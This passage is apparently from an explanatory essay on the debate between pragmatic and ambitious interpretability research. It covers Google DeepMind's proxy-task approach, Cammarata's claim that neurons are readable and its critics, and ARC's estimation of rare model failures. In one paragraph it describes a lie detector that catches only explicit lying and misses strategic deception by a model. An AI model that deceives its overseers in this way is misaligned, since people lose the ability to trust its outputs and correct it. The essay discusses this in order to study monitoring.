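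These needs would be just as pressing if complete understanding were certain to arrive in fifteen years, so the change of priorities is weaker evidence against the ambitious aim than it may appear. Anthropic also still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies these questions at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components.

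### The case for the ambitious aim

Only part of the field had moved with the laboratories. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page gave 100 to 200 for attempts to reverse-engineer models. Leo Gao, one of the researchers listed on that page, published a defence of the ambitious aim in December 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement.

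Critics worry that proxy tasks favour quick gains over understanding. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of mechanics or evolution before developing the theory, and having to drop any plan that would take more than ten years. Google DeepMind's team recommends checking exploratory work periodically, often after as little as two weeks, and work that needs a year of false starts would fail many of these checks.

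The team concedes that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But it argues that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. People can also choose to continue a project at the two-week check. Newton and Darwin are a selective sample, since people remember the long investigations that succeeded. The team seems right that the hard part is knowing which ideas deserve persistence, but a short trial is a poor way to recognise an idea that takes years to produce results.

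A method can also do well on a proxy task and fail at the real one. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it has explicitly thought "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. Researchers who understood how the model came to lie could see this weakness before the detector failed. Understanding why a method works also gives researchers a better chance of predicting when it will stop working on future models.

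Nanda and his colleagues accept that people who expect future AI to be very different from today's language models have more reason to prefer foundational research. They doubt that anyone can tell in advance which findings will carry over, and note that much existing mechanistic work doesn't. But they cite superposition as a topic that has remained relevant for years and across architectures.

Cammarata argues instead that the ambitious aim may be easier than people thought. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study a network directly and have AI agents run the experiments on a large scale. Some of the earlier evidence that networks are hopelessly complex would then have been misread. For example, a neuron in an early image model became famous for responding to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks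 it was detecting a V shape common to both.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes the claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Potts has defended interpretability against its critics, so not everyone who doubts the essay doubts the field. Hilton's figure and the finding that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job could both be true, because a person could know the main job of most neurons and still understand very little of what they compute together.

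Hilton's organisation is itself trying to get more out of a model's structure than testing can provide. It wants to estimate how often a model will fail, including failures too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal conditions, A and B, occur together, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both occur on one input in 100 million:

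1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Suppose a model fails only when two independent conditions, A and B, occur together, and each occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. A million random tests would contain about 100 examples of each condition but would have only a 1% chance of including the failure. Someone who could see from the weights that A and B together cause the failure could estimate its rate without observing it.

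The estimate depends on A and B being independent. If B is present in 1% of the cases that have A, the failure happens once in a million inputs, 100 times as often as the estimate, and a million tests would still have about a 37% chance of missing it. A good estimate therefore requires knowing which internal conditions tend to occur together, as well as what each one does. Estimating the failure rate is a more modest aim than proving something about every input, because an estimate can tolerate some error. It would still require understanding most of what matters in the network, and nobody understands a large model that well.

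### Disagreements about facts and about time

Some of these disputes are empirical. Researchers can measure whether replacements built from explanations are getting closer to the original models, and whether this continues as the models grow. They can also test whether the messy part of a network consists of separate rules that AI agents could catalogue, or of interactions that cannot be catalogued. To test whether deeper understanding helps with rare failures, researchers could plant failures in a model, have one group predict its failures from its mechanisms and another from ordinary tests, and compare both sets of predictions with the planted failures.

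Other disputes are about how to use limited time. A programme that needs ten years is of little use to someone who expects dangerous AI within three, even if it is sure to succeed, but someone who expects to have twenty years can wait for it. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to plan as though the ambitious aim will fail, whereas Nanda and his colleagues argue only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one.

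Small differences in estimated probability can change whether it is better to pursue a complete account of a model or more pragmatic work. Suppose a complete account would be worth 100 units of safety and has a 2% chance of arriving in time, while pragmatic work has a 60% chance of providing 5 units. Pragmatic work then has the higher expected value, 3 units compared with 2. If the chance of a complete account is 4%, its expected value rises to 4 units and it becomes the better choice, but no proposed experiment could distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance.
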